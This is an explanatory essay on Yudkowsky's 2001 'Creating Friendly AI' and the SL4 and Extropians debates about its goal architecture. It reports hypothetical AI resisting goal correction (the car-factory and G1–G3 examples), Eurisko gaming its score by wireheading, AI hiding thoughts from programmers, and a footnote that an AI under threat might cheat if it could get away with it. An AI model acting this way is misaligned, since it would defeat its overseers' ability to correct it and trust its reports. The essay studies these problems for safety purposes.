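# The Goal Architecture of Creating Friendly AI and Its Critics on the SL4 Mailing List

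## The document, the mailing list and the problem they addressed

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (CFAI), a book-length work by Eliezer Yudkowsky from 2001, presents a design for an artificial intelligence that would stay benevolent while rewriting its own code. It focuses on the AI's goal architecture, meaning how the system represents the outcomes it aims at, how it derives small aims from large ones, and what could lead it to change either. Yudkowsky called the behaviour he wanted "Friendliness", capitalised as a technical term. The term refers to outward conduct that people would roughly call friendly, whatever produces it inside the machine. He wanted this behaviour from every AI able to make plans in the real world, including any that had become far more intelligent than its makers.

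The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence published *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky had founded the non-profit in 2000 with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its original aim was to speed up the development of AI, but over the following years it shifted its focus to the dangers. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013.

Much of the argument about CFAI took place on SL4, an email list that Yudkowsky had started. The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the list's first message to 6 February 2000 and the institute's founding to July of that year. SL4 stands for "Shock Level Four". An early member explains the name in a memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*. Yudkowsky had argued on the Extropians list, an older forum for enthusiasts of radical future technology, that most people cannot think coherently about inventions too many "shock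 levels" beyond what they already know. He then split off a new list for the most shocking material. Its main topic was human-level AI and whether it would be safe by default, with Yudkowsky arguing that it would be dangerous. In a 2002 notice, *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky described SL4 as a moderated "topic focus" list that favored advanced questions over "rehashing the basics".

The list's participants are only partly clear. The memoir names the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI developer Ben Goertzel among the big figures of the time, but its writer no longer remembers who was on which list. Goertzel certainly posted to SL4, and Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, did so later. Both had their own AI designs or safety proposals, so CFAI's sharpest early critics were people who shared most of its premises.

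CFAI began as a digression from *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which Yudkowsky published in 2000. A notice from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, described it as a paper on building a general intelligence. In September 2000 he paused work on it to write what he expected to be a small companion piece on Friendliness. By 18 April 2001, when he circulated a draft for comment with the message *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, the companion piece ran to 740 kilobytes, more than twice the length of the rest of the work. He split the two into separate documents in May and released version 1.0 of CFAI on 15 June, at 909 kilobytes, alongside a set of guidelines for AI developers.

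The published text opens with two endorsements. Goertzel, then chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, called it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". Drexler credited the institute with starting to fill "one of the greatest remaining blank spots in the picture of humanity's future". Neither man said there that the design was correct, and Goertzel was already arguing with Yudkowsky about it.

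### Goal systems, seed AI and wireheading

A goal system is the part of a mind that ranks possible outcomes and selects actions by their predicted results. Yudkowsky starts with a thermostat, which turns on the cooling at 74 degrees Fahrenheit and the heating at 72, and so steers the room towards 73. A thermostat has no picture of the room, but a mind with goals has one picture of the world as it is and another of the world as desired, and it chooses the action whose predicted outcome matches the second. Its choices therefore depend on its beliefs as much as on its goals. For example, a mind that wants a wet sponge and believes that fire makes sponges wet will set the sponge on fire. In this vocabulary, saying that an AI "wants" something need not imply that it has feelings. A supergoal is something the AI wants for its own sake, and a subgoal is something it wants only because it predicts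 a benefit to a supergoal.

A seed AI is an AI designed to improve its own code and then improve the result. The nearest precedent Yudkowsky could find was Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described in 1983. Eurisko consisted almost entirely of heuristics, which were rules of thumb written as program fragments, and some of them rewrote others. One heuristic changed "investigate extreme cases" to "investigate cases close to extremes". Eurisko had no general intelligence and never came near redesigning itself as a whole. Yudkowsky expected recursive self-improvement from a system that could redesign itself as a whole. An AI that speeds up its own search for better algorithms finds the next improvement sooner, and the one after that sooner still.

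In a hard takeoff, this loop carries an AI from human level or below to superintelligence within days or hours. A team might leave a system on Friday that debugs code about as well as a student, and return on Monday to find that it no longer needs them. Yudkowsky thought this was the most likely outcome. He was also in a hurry. The institute's short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), states that the institute believed true AI was possible within ten years, though it admits that the estimate was not a cautious one. True AI did not arrive in that time. Goertzel expected an AI that would grow gradually more intelligent inside the human economy. In an email sent before the draft's release, *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, Yudkowsky said he hoped either to change Goertzel's mind or to persuade him that designers should prepare for a hard takeoff anyway.

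Eurisko also provided an example of wireheading, which means changing the indicator of success instead of achieving success. (The word comes from Larry Niven's fiction, in which people run electric current into the pleasure centres of their brains.) One of Eurisko's heuristics quickly earned nearly the highest possible score, and at first Lenat's team could not see why. Whenever another heuristic produced a valuable conjecture, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. Lenat stopped this by moving a small part of the program to where the heuristics could not change it.

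Some people concluded that every intelligent system must end up this way, because whatever registers success becomes the real goal. Yudkowsky gave three replies. First, an automatic system registers success in humans, but a conscious thought could do this in an AI. Second, if the indicator of success did displace the goal, then the AI's belief about the indicator should displace the indicator, and the process has no obvious stopping point. Third, and most subtly, an AI judges possible futures by the goal it has now. Suppose an AI that aims to cure patients keeps a count of cures and considers setting that count to an enormous number. It predicts that the count will be high but the patients will still be sick, so it rates the plan poorly.

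This reply works for an AI that judges plans by their effects on the world and predicts those effects well. Eurisko did neither, and the reply doesn't protect a learning system that strengthens whatever came before a high score. Yudkowsky accepted that wireheading could still happen as a malfunction. For a young AI he kept a version of Lenat's ban, but the AI would believe, on its programmers' word, that tampering with its goal system was probably a very bad idea. The ban would loosen as the AI became able to predict what a particular change would do.

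### What a solution may not rely on

CFAI's constraints come from an engineer's notion of caution, which Yudkowsky asked designers of Friendly AI to adopt. A cautious forecaster of a toll bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, mostly fifteen-ton trucks.

| | The comfortable assumption | The assumption to design for |
|---|---|---|
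| Pace of self-improvement | Months or years, with human help | Weeks or hours, without it |
| The AI's power | It must cooperate with people to survive | It has its own advanced nanotechnology |
| Room for error | Someone can unplug the first version | The first version must contain no irrecoverable error |
| Inspection | People can read the AI's thinking | The AI could probably hide hostile thoughts if it tried |
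| The programmers | They have fully understood the problem | They have made fundamental philosophical mistakes |

He defended this partly by pointing to the stakes. A superintelligence would put everyone at risk, rather than the few million people endangered by a traffic-control AI, so even a small chance of one deserves serious preparation. He also saw that a designer can be too cautious. He was not sure that any amount of programming would survive a system's rise to superintelligence if the system was stupid enough at the start.

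Under these assumptions, a solution must not depend on the AI having limited intelligence, believing something false, or being restrained by force, though any of these might work for a while. Suppose a programmer writes special code that makes an AI believe the sky is green and ignore all evidence to the contrary. A young AI will believe it, but once the AI can examine its own beliefs, it will eventually notice that no evidence supports this one, trace it to the code and remove it. Force fails for a related reason. A seed AI has full access to its own program, so it will keep a restraint there only as long as it sees a reason to.

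This leads to CFAI's most distinctive requirement, that a safeguard must be one the AI would restore if somebody deleted it. Yudkowsky compares such a safeguard to a fast sorting algorithm. If somebody replaces the fast algorithm with a slow one, the AI will switch back, and if its memory of the fast one is also erased, it will eventually reinvent it, because speed serves its goals. Programmers may install things that a young AI could not have worked out alone, provided that it would eventually have arrived at them.

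The rule that the AI must not hide its thoughts from the programmers is an example of a safeguard the AI might choose to restore if it were removed. The programmers observe the AI, compare its idea of Friendliness with their own better one, and correct the difference. This helps an AI that wants to be Friendly, so hiding its thoughts would work against its own goal. If a later version of the AI concludes that it ought to hide something, either the AI has gone wrong or the programmers are about to make a serious mistake, and the later version's reasoning might look the same in both cases. Yudkowsky judged the first case both more probable and more disastrous. The present AI therefore has grounds to help build a safeguard that its later self cannot defeat, such as a readable log of its thoughts on storage it cannot alter. If someone deleted the log, an AI that still held these beliefs would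 rebuild it.

All of this depends on the AI wanting Friendliness in the first place and accepting the programmers as better judges than itself. Yudkowsky put the first condition bluntly: "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." The log helps only because the AI sets it up beforehand, while the goal is intact.

### Resentment and the adversarial attitude

If restraint is useless, it matters a great deal whether an AI would oppose its makers. Yudkowsky argued in a long chapter that an AI would not have the resentment that usually motivates such opposition in fiction. Human ancestors lived for millions of years in groups where politics helped determine who got food and mates. Natural selection equipped them to notice exploitation, hate low status and overthrow the chief when they could. Such complex machinery would not appear in an AI's source code by accident.

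His worked example is an AI being punched on the nose. A human would clench their fists before thinking. An inexperienced AI would register an unexpected bad event and perhaps decide to stand somewhere else next time. If it knew more about people, it would infer that the attacker meant to do damage, and would look for ways to block the fist, change the attacker's decision or remove the motive behind it. Hitting back would make sense to the AI only if it understood deterrence, since otherwise the blow seems merely to injure someone else.

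People who heard this tended to answer that a clever AI would discover that retaliation is useful and then build itself a reflex for it. Yudkowsky estimated the gain in speed at between 0.01 and 1 per cent, because a fast computer can re-derive a known conclusion almost instantly. The reflex would also make the AI retaliate in situations where retaliation harmed its existing goals, so by those goals it would do more harm than good. He made the same argument about selfishness, which he thought evolution adds to a mind, so a designer does not need to remove it.

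The argument works well against the idea that intelligence automatically produces hostility, but it is weaker for an AI that learns its behaviour from people. Yudkowsky touched on this in a footnote, allowing that a fairly stupid AI might retrieve "punch back" from its memories of human literature, or might just as easily burst into tears. The language models of the 2020s learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they do not start as the blank slate in his example.

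An AI without resentment can still be dangerous. Yudkowsky imagined a traffic controller that runs over pedestrians to keep the cars moving. It acts without malice, but nothing in its goals counts against hitting them. *What is Friendly AI?* gives a less violent example, in which an AI in a car factory has the fixed supergoal of painting cars green and the factory decides to switch to red. The AI resists the change, without pride or anger, because it predicts that with a new goal it would paint fewer cars green.

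Yudkowsky rejected a design habit he called the "adversarial attitude", which treats the AI as an opponent with a nature of its own and piles up prohibitions to hold that nature down. *What is Friendly AI?* compares this to charging at full speed into a door that one believes is locked and finding it ajar. He also expected the habit to do harm, because once a design contains a rule that the AI would reject on reflection, every gain in intelligence threatens that rule. The designers add a second rule to protect the first, then others to block lines of thought that might lead to it, and before long a less intelligent AI would suit them better.

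He still wanted precautions, but ones that the programmers and the AI agreed on. If asked about another AI that was new and untested, a Friendly AI would recommend safeguards. Because it would have no special attachment to itself, it should recommend the same safeguards for itself.

### Timeline

Yudkowsky released *Creating Friendly AI* (CFAI) in 2001. In January of that year, in an exchange posted on his blog, *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather*, Goertzel had doubted that Friendliness would last a hundred generations of self-replicating AIs. He compared CFAI with the goals of his own planned system in a March 2002 SL4 post, *Novamente goal system*. In 2003 Hibbard published a critique that accused the institute of neglecting politics, among other things. Yudkowsky replied on 10 May in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003). In *SIAI critique*, his index of the dispute, Hibbard mentions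 the lively SL4 discussion that followed his critique. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a replacement, coherent extrapolated volition, which would aim an AI at what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. He later declared CFAI obsolete.

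## One supergoal, and programmers' statements as evidence

In Yudkowsky's design, a Friendly AI has exactly one supergoal, Friendliness. All its other goals are subgoals, linked in chains where each child goal serves a parent goal. For example, getting into the car is a child goal of driving to work, which is a child goal of doing one's job, which is a child goal of making money. If a prediction fails somewhere along the chain, the goals below it no longer serve a purpose, so someone who has lost the car keys stops wanting to get into the car and looks for a train instead.

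The AI must therefore value its other activities, such as improving its own code, answering its users or exploring out of curiosity, only to the extent that it predicts they will serve Friendliness.

### How desirability flows backward

Suppose an AI rates the future in which it takes action A at 23.75, and the future in which it doesn't at 8.94. A is then worth the difference, 14.81. If some event E has an 83 per cent chance of leading to A, E becomes a child goal worth 83 per cent of that, or 12.29. If the AI then learns that one of A's consequences is less valuable than it thought, and the first rating drops to 19, A's value falls to 10.06 and E's to 8.35. E's value changes automatically because it is calculated from A's.

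Yudkowsky describes the full rule in words, which come to this formula for the desirability of an action *a*:

$$D(a) = \sum_{w} P(w \mid a) \sum_{i} d_i F_i(w)$$

Here *w* runs over the possible states of the world after the action, *P(w | a)* is the probability that the action produces that state, *d* is the desirability of each supergoal, and *F* is how fully the state fulfils it. A Friendly AI has one supergoal, so the inner sum has one term. Subgoals do not appear in the formula, and an AI with enough computing power could do without them by working out the effect of every action on the supergoal directly. Real systems need subgoals as stored intermediate results. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, searched enormous numbers of moves but still had to judge positions by counting pieces, though pieces have value only as a means of winning.

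Desirability usually passes down a whole chain of subgoals, but not always. Studying Latin leads to knowing a foreign language, and knowing a foreign language normally lets you chat with people abroad, but studying Latin doesn't help you do that. A system that passed value mechanically from link to link would enrol in the Latin class anyway. Yudkowsky's AI would skip it, because in his design "desirability" just means how far something leads to the supergoal, and the AI has to check that the particular route gets there.

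He calls an arrangement like this a cleanly causal goal system. It contains only supergoals, beliefs and decisions, since each subgoal is the same thing as a belief about what leads to what. To talk such an AI out of a subgoal, you would show it evidence that the subgoal doesn't work.

This is why he insists that Friendliness does not overrule the AI's other goals. Overruling would require a second goal that the AI wanted for its own sake. An AI that wanted self-improvement in this way would still want it when it did people no good, and Friendliness would have to overrule that desire each time. In a cleanly causal system, the AI has no desire to begin with for a plan that doesn't lead to Friendliness.

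Yudkowsky's main example is self-improvement. Programmers may want a young AI to spend most of its time improving itself and little of it helping the few people within reach. He tells them to ask why they want this. Their reason is that a more capable Friendly AI would later do people far more good. They should give the AI that reason, rather than take the tempting shortcut of making self-improvement a separate supergoal valued above Friendliness. Self-improvement then gets most of its value from future Friendliness, and the AI will work on it for most of the day. A change that made the AI smarter but less Friendly would have zero or negative value, while an AI with self-improvement as a supergoal would count the same change as a success.

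He generalized this into a rule that programmers should never make one of their own subgoals a supergoal in the AI. If they feel they must, either the AI lacks some part of ordinary goal-directed thinking or the programmers have not worked out their own motives.

### Subgoal stomp

Yudkowsky calls it a "subgoal stomp" when a subgoal damages the supergoal it is meant to serve. In his standard scenario, somebody asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone. In a Friendly AI, solving the problem would be a subgoal of granting people's requests, so the plan would kill the person whose request it was meant to grant. He compares this mistake to putting on your shoes before your socks.

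People used the phrase in arguments before version 1.0 came out. In April 2001, John Marlow joked on the Extropians list that the only way to get rid of some problems was to get rid of human beings, and Yudkowsky replied by pointing out the stomp.

A stomp can happen in a well-designed system if the AI doesn't look far enough ahead. Checking every consequence of every action would take too much computing power, so the AI needs a quick way to tell which actions deserve a long look. People do this easily. They know to check the pavement before pushing a refrigerator out of a third-floor window, but don't bother before opening a bottle of Coke. For an AI, Yudkowsky suggests counting the grams of matter that an action would affect. By that measure, a plan to rebuild the solar system would immediately call for a closer look. He also wants the AI to recheck the whole chain from subgoal to supergoal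 before it acts, in case a parent goal has lapsed since it made the plan.

Habit can also cause errors. In Yudkowsky's example, a programmer asks the AI the time every evening for eight weeks, always between 6:22 and 6:53. One evening she asks at 7:13, and the AI, which has got used to starting its answer with a six, tells her that it is 6:13. Yudkowsky chose an error that no human would make because he thought people who worried about habits taking over from goals were usually picturing human ambitions. His AI would regard the habit as a fault and try to prevent similar ones by recording which subgoal each shortcut came from, so that it could drop the shortcut when it dropped the subgoal. He did think habits were a real danger in decisions that modify the goal system itself.

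The programmers can also cause the stomp by making proving the Riemann hypothesis a supergoal. In their own minds it was a subgoal, surrounded by things they took for granted, such as wanting somebody alive to read the proof. Copying only the goal into the AI leaves those out. Yudkowsky thought people who wanted to "control" an AI were usually proposing this, without realising it, when they asked for some rule or task to be made absolute.

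He offered some reassurance about the first kind of stomp. An AI intelligent enough to dismantle the solar system would be intelligent enough to notice that this is unfriendly, and a system prone to such errors would first make many harmless ones in the laboratory. The second argument fits badly with the hard takeoff he told designers to prepare for, which might leave little time to observe harmless errors. The first doesn't depend on the takeoff's speed, but it does require the right supergoal, since an AI with a faulty idea of Friendliness could foresee every consequence of its plan and approve of them all.

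### Objections to a single supergoal

People had been arguing with Yudkowsky about this structure since at least September 2000, when he was starting on what became CFAI. In a thread on the Extropians list called *Why would AI want to be friendly?*, he had to explain that the supergoal would be in the machine because the programming team would put it there. He also complained that nobody else in the discussion was distinguishing supergoals from subgoals. He said that past a certain level of intelligence, you can tell an AI what to do but not how to do it.

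The participant Emlyn asked whether the goals formed a strict hierarchy or a network, in which two goals might each be partly a subgoal of the other. In CFAI they form a network. One child goal can serve several parents, and a goal can be a parent in one relation and a child in another. For example, being healthy may help you work, and working may pay for the doctor. But desirability must ultimately come from the supergoal, so two goals that support only each other have none.

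Emlyn could not see how curiosity would be a subgoal. Yudkowsky explained that curiosity helps the AI think, learn and discover, which helps it manipulate reality, and that the better it manipulates reality, the more efficiently Friendly it can be. Eugene Leitl, another list member, replied the next day that the same efficiency would serve the opposite purpose equally well, since "a totally impotent devil is not much of a devil."

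Leitl was right, and CFAI agrees with him. In it, Yudkowsky calls self-improvement and curiosity "convergent" subgoals, meaning ones that AIs with many different supergoals would arrive at. He also includes two dangerous ones, protecting the current supergoal from any change and turning human bodies into computing hardware. He answers that a subgoal doesn't gain extra weight in one mind because many possible minds would share it. A Friendly AI that worked out the advantages of more hardware would still find that killing people to get it defeats the purpose. He also says that the subgoal of turning people into hardware is the main reason to make sure the first superintelligence is Friendly. The structure therefore makes the AI effective at pursuing whatever supergoal the programmers give it, but doesn't help them choose one.

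People repeatedly asked Yudkowsky whether an AI might come to find curiosity more interesting than Friendliness and rank it higher. He thought the question made sense for a human but was gibberish for an AI. On one reading, "interesting" means that something in the mind automatically produces positive feedback while the AI is, say, solving a chess problem, and that this feedback strengthens its thoughts about curiosity. Evolution gave people machinery of that kind. A cleanly causal system values curiosity only as far as it predicts a benefit from it, and enjoying the work would not change the prediction. This is a good reply for the design as written, but an AI trained by reward, as Bill Hibbard later proposed on SL4, would have a different design.

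Yudkowsky worried that an AI's subgoals would grow rich with experience while Friendliness at the top stayed "crystalline and brittle." Good chess strategy is the same for a Friendly AI and a hostile one, and so is most of what any AI does from moment to moment. Dan Fabulich quoted this worry back to him on the Extropians list in September 2000. CFAI contains a partial remedy. Its goal system keeps a separate branch for being Friendly to people now, alongside the much larger one for the future, partly to give the AI regular practice in what Friendliness involves. The AI should also look for ambiguous cases and ask the programmers about them. It is hard to say whether this would keep pace with the rest of a fast-growing mind, because the AI is designed to give most of its attention to the branch for the future.

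That imbalance raises the old moral objection that an AI whose actions all get their value from a large future benefit could justify doing almost anything now. Yudkowsky noticed that his account of self-improvement might make readers nervous for this reason, and he directed them to what he called injunctions, rules that the AI follows even when it reasons that it should do otherwise. His everyday example is a traveller who always leaves for the airport half an hour early. The extra time is usually wasted, but she can't list everything that might delay her, such as twisting an ankle in the terminal, and missing the plane is much worse than waiting for it. Similarly, an AI should obey a rule against concealing its actions from its programmers if it is more likely to break the rule mistakenly than correctly, and if the mistakes would do much more harm than the correct exceptions would do good.

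An injunction is still a subgoal. The AI follows it because it predicts that following the rule without exception serves Friendliness better than judging each case. That prediction depends on the AI being fallible, and Yudkowsky thought it was probably safe to let an injunction lapse once the AI had passed human intelligence by a healthy margin. Injunctions therefore protect people while the AI is immature, but a mature AI would again weigh means against ends, with its idea of Friendliness as the only check.

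On SL4, the disagreement was often about timing. In March 2002 Goertzel gave a fair summary of the single-supergoal design, though his own planned system had no built-in hierarchy of goals. That May he doubted that anybody could predict the stability of such a design before there were AIs of roughly chimpanzee intelligence to experiment on, and Yudkowsky replied. Durant Schoon, a list member who defended Yudkowsky against Hibbard in May 2003, named Goertzel and the AI developer Peter Voss as opponents of the view that nobody should try to build a mind without first finding a way to make it competent at choosing its successors' values. Schoon suspected that they were disputing when to work on Friendliness, not whether to. By his account, Voss objected to Yudkowsky's order of work. Schoon thought the answer depended on how cautious you want to be and how seriously you take a danger that arises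 too quickly for people to correct.

CFAI replies to the objection about timing that putting the structure in early adds little overhead. Yudkowsky admitted that its main benefit for a primitive AI would be future safety, not present intelligence. But he claimed that a well-designed system of this kind would never run more than 1 per cent slower than one that spread desirability by association, and that it would behave more sensibly. He offered these claims as a challenge, without a working system to measure. They also don't address Goertzel's point that nobody could yet tell whether the structure would hold.

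In February 2002, a poster called Zero Powers told Yudkowsky on the Extropians list that distinguishing supergoals from subgoals did not resolve the problem. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that the distinction was meant to clarify the question and that resolving it needed a lot more theory.

### Programmer affirmations

A young AI knows too little to make most of the predictions this design requires. Its programmers can see that curiosity is useful, but the AI has not yet discovered anything. Yudkowsky has them type in the sentence "curiosity leads to discoveries" rather than write a love of curiosity into the code, which is the shortcut he warned against. The AI treats the keystrokes as evidence, as it would a picture from a camera, because the programmers are more likely to type the sentence if curiosity does lead to discoveries. He calls such a sentence a programmer affirmation.

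Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, determines how much the AI should learn from an affirmation. Yudkowsky introduces the theorem with the example of a medical test for a cancer that one person in a hundred has. The test misses 2 per cent of the people who have the cancer and gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of those who don't. Among 10,000 people, 98 who are ill and 990 who are healthy will test positive, so somebody who tests positive has about a 9 per cent chance of being ill. Most people, including doctors, guess about 90 per cent.

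An affirmation works like a test with almost no false alarms. In the curiosity example, the AI starts out giving curiosity only a 10 per cent chance of leading to discoveries. It then imagines 100,000 possible worlds and sorts them by what is true and what the programmers type.

| | Worlds where curiosity leads to discoveries | Worlds where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers affirm that it does | 9,000 | 9 |
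| Programmers affirm that it does not | 100 | 72,000 |
| Programmers don't mention it | 900 | 17,991 |
| Total | 10,000 | 90,000 |

After the affirmation, the AI knows that it is in one of the 9,009 worlds in the first row. Curiosity leads to discoveries in 9,000 of them, so the AI's confidence that curiosity is useful rises from 10 to 99.90 per cent. The opposite statement would have raised its confidence that curiosity is useless from 90 to 99.86 per cent. Because programmers are more likely to mention a useful trick than to leave it out, even silence would have raised that confidence to 95.24 per cent, an effect Yudkowsky had not intended.

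He made up the figures but chose their proportions deliberately. The 9 matters most, because nearly all of the jump in the AI's confidence comes from expecting a false "yes" in only 0.01 per cent of the worlds where curiosity is useless. If the programmers affirmed half as many of the true cases, 4,500, the AI would still end up 99.8 per cent confident. If they wrongly affirmed 1 per cent of the false cases, the 9 worlds would become 900, and its confidence would reach only about 91 per cent.

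This gives the programmers a practical reason to be honest about their doubts. A programmer anxious about an AI's safety might type that a rule is 99 per cent certain when she privately thinks 80. The AI will eventually notice that one in five of her "99 per cent" statements turns out false, and from then on it will read "99 per cent" as 80. She then loses a way of telling the AI when she really is sure. Yudkowsky thought an unguarded "I really, really don't think you should do this!" would work better, since the AI ought to treat a programmer's extreme nervousness as evidence that something is wrong.

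The AI should outgrow its reliance on the programmers' affirmations. At first it may have only their word that some behaviour will lead to Friendliness, for reasons it is too young to understand. With experience it learns what the words refer to and tests the claim. Once it has enough evidence of its own, the programmers' word no longer matters and the claim becomes an ordinary belief. Until then it is free to note that it thinks the programmers are mistaken but is going along with them because it is young and unsure. Yudkowsky regarded this as a crucial part of cooperating with people, not as disobedience.

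For this to work, the AI must be able to abandon a bad idea without anything like pain or frustration. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a naive AI that wants to make a loud noise and has a camera, a microphone and a monitor. During a thunderstorm it notices that bangs follow flashes, and that brighter flashes bring louder bangs sooner. It becomes 80 per cent confident that flashes cause bangs, and expects that, if they do, a flash will produce a bang 95 per cent of the time. It then considers flashing its monitor. If a bang has a value of 100 and a flash has a value of −1, the expected value of trying is about 74 higher than that of doing nothing. The AI flashes its monitor, but no bang follows.

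Silence would be rare if the hypothesis were true (4 worlds out of 80) and certain if it were false (all of the other 20). The AI's confidence therefore falls to 4 in 24, or about 17 per cent. Another attempt is still worth about 15. After a second silence, the confidence is near 1 per cent and the expected gain is too small to justify another attempt, so the AI stops. An AI that spread desirability by association would have come to value flashes themselves because they go with bangs, and would have kept flashing its monitor.

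People objected to Yudkowsky that an AI with no independent drive to explore would be too "utilitarian" and would give up on curiosity permanently after a few failures. He answered that the programmers should tell it in advance how often curiosity fails. Suppose they affirm, with 98 per cent confidence, that about one attempt in a thousand brings a very large reward. The AI then expects most attempts to fail, so each failure barely lowers its confidence. It would need 1,694 failures in a row to bring that confidence down to 90 per cent, and 8,483 to reach 1 per cent. A subgoal can therefore be as persistent as a drive, but much of what the AI did early on would depend on numbers it had taken on trust.

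### The crisis of Bayesian affirmation

A young AI has hardly any experience of people, so its figure of 0.01 per cent for the rate of false statements by the programmers comes from the programmers themselves. Yudkowsky called this "an unfortunate circularity" and described the trouble it could cause.

1. An affirmation persuades the AI only because the AI believes that its programmers rarely affirm anything false.
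2. That belief is itself something the programmers affirmed.
3. Trustworthy programmers would say that they are trustworthy, and untrustworthy ones might well say the same. Hearing it tells the AI little about which kind it has.
4. If the AI has a reason for distrust that did not come from the programmers, no number of further statements from them can cancel it.

Yudkowsky imagines a mature AI that reads the internet, learns something about human nature and decides that there is at least a 0.2 per cent chance that its programmers are deluded. If they are, they have vastly overstated their confidence in everything, including their own reliability. From then on, the AI will put no more than 99.8 per cent confidence in anything on their word alone, even if they type that they are 100 per cent sure.

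The less likely a claim seemed beforehand, the lower the limit a small suspicion puts on the AI's confidence. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 0.2 per cent chance that the programmers would have affirmed the value of curiosity whether or not it had any. That adds about 180 worlds to the 9 in the table in which they affirm it wrongly, and lowers the AI's confidence from 99.90 per cent to about 98 per cent.

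The programmers can't avoid the AI's doubt by writing a belief straight into the source code instead of affirming it, because the AI will eventually realise who wrote the code. Yudkowsky used this argument against proposals for unbreakable prohibitions. An AI might come to trust somebody absolutely if it found good grounds, but nobody can program absolute trust into an AI that has its own reasons for doubt.

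He did not think a 0.2 per cent suspicion of its programmers would turn the AI against them. He hoped it would rate its own chance of falling into a self-sealing delusion at over 2 per cent. An AI that distrusts itself more than it distrusts its programmers still has good reason to keep the safeguards they agreed on.

Honest errors do limited damage for a similar reason. If the AI catches its programmers in a mistake about chess, the cause of that mistake need not have affected their understanding of how to detect mistakes. The AI can therefore still look for other mistakes using the error-checking methods they taught it. Many such errors would lower its confidence in their later affirmations, which Yudkowsky considered embarrassing but survivable.

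A lie is different because its motive gives the liar reason to deceive the AI about other things too. The AI would expect someone willing to deceive it about one question to deceive it about the methods that could expose the deception, about the code, and above all about whether programmers tell the truth. It would then have no reliable way to find out how far the lying went. A suspected lie need not have this effect if the AI thinks it improbable. In the worst case, the AI catches the programmers lying about something basic to its goals, then catches them in further lies to protect the first. It might have to discard nearly everything they ever told it and rebuild from whatever it knew about Friendliness that did not depend on their word. Yudkowsky's later layers of the design are meant to ensure that it has some such knowledge. In a footnote he suggests that the AI might still trust *Creating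 Friendly AI*, provided the Singularity Institute had no part in the deception.

He called this kind of shock a philosophical crisis and stressed that the AI would not be malfunctioning. A sensible person who followed its reasoning would find no error in it.

He argues that the circle does no harm as long as it is true, and that the AI can test it. If the programmers affirm 100 statements with 95 per cent confidence and 95 turn out to be correct, the AI was right to believe them when they said they were reliable. This is convincing for claims about curiosity or chess. Every learner has to begin by believing somebody, and an AI that can check its teachers' record is better off than one with their opinions fixed in its code.

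The word "true" supports this defence less than it seems to, though. A young AI with honest programmers and a young AI with skilful liars would start from the same trust, for the same reason, and neither could tell which it was. The circularity is harmless only for the AI with honest programmers. Testing would distinguish the two cases, but only through claims that the AI is able to check. An AI that is too young to see why something will eventually lead to Friendliness can't check a promise that it will, and the design relies on such promises most heavily when the AI knows least.

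A good record on other subjects would give the AI only limited reason to trust its programmers about the supergoal. Yudkowsky argues that a mistake on one question is little evidence of a mistake on another unless the two share a cause, and the same must apply to successes. Programmers who have been right about a hundred heuristics may still be wrong about what an AI should do for people, or about whose interests they have in mind, and the AI cannot check this with an experiment like the one with the monitor and the thunder.

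## Treating the supergoal as an uncertain description

An AI that learns from evidence can drop a subgoal that turns out not to work, but this learning gives it no reason to give up a supergoal. In CFAI, Yudkowsky imagines an AI with three supergoals, G1, G2 and G3, whose programmers want to remove G3. The AI expects all three goals to be fulfilled if it blocks the change, but only G1 and G2 if it allows the change, because its future self would no longer work towards G3. It judges these outcomes by its current goals, which still include G3, so it blocks the change. The AI in the car factory resisted the switch from green to red for the same reason.

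A footnote gives one exception. The AI may have reason to change its goals if someone threatens to destroy it otherwise, though it would do better to cheat if it thought it could get away with it.

Subgoals don't cause this trouble. Suppose the AI pursues S1 because it predicts that S1 leads to G1. It won't want to delete S1 without a reason, but it will approve in advance of the rule "if evidence shows that S1 doesn't lead to G1, drop S1", because it expects such evidence to turn up only if S1 really is useless. Protecting S1 from the evidence would harm G1. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to accept corrections to its supergoal in the same way, which required something that the supergoal, as written, could fail to serve.

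Yudkowsky called his solution external reference semantics. The AI treats the written content of its supergoal as a set of hypotheses about Friendliness, which exists outside the AI. Friendliness is the standard for correcting the description, as G1 is for S1, so an AI that protected the description from correction would be working against Friendliness.

### Three ways to represent an aim

Suppose an AI stores a description of Friendliness, such as "fulfil people's requests and don't violate their wishes", under the label G0025. Yudkowsky distinguishes three things the AI might be trying to achieve, each leading to different behaviour when something threatens to change the description.

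| What the AI is trying to achieve | If it considers swapping the description for an easier one | If the programmers correct the description |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever G0025 contains | It approves, which is wireheading | It accepts if the new content is no harder to achieve |
| This particular description | It refuses | It refuses |
| An outside thing that the description approximates | It refuses | It accepts the correction as information about the thing |

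An AI that aims to achieve whatever G0025 contains can consider replacing that content with something trivial. It approves the change because the resulting future achieves what G0025 would then contain. Yudkowsky's usual reply to wireheading is that an AI judges possible futures by its current goal. That doesn't help here, because this AI's current goal is to achieve whatever G0025 contains, including any replacement.

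The AI avoids this problem if it aims at the description itself. A future in which it has swapped its goal for a trivial one doesn't fulfil the present description, so the AI rejects that future. But it also rejects the programmers' improvements for the same reason, as the AI with G1, G2 and G3 did.

With external reference semantics, the AI distinguishes between Friendliness itself, its data about Friendliness, and its current description of Friendliness. Most of the time it treats the description as if it were Friendliness, because it has nothing better to use. But editing the description doesn't change Friendliness, so the AI achieves nothing by doing it. In contrast, the AI may learn something new about Friendliness from a statement by the programmers.

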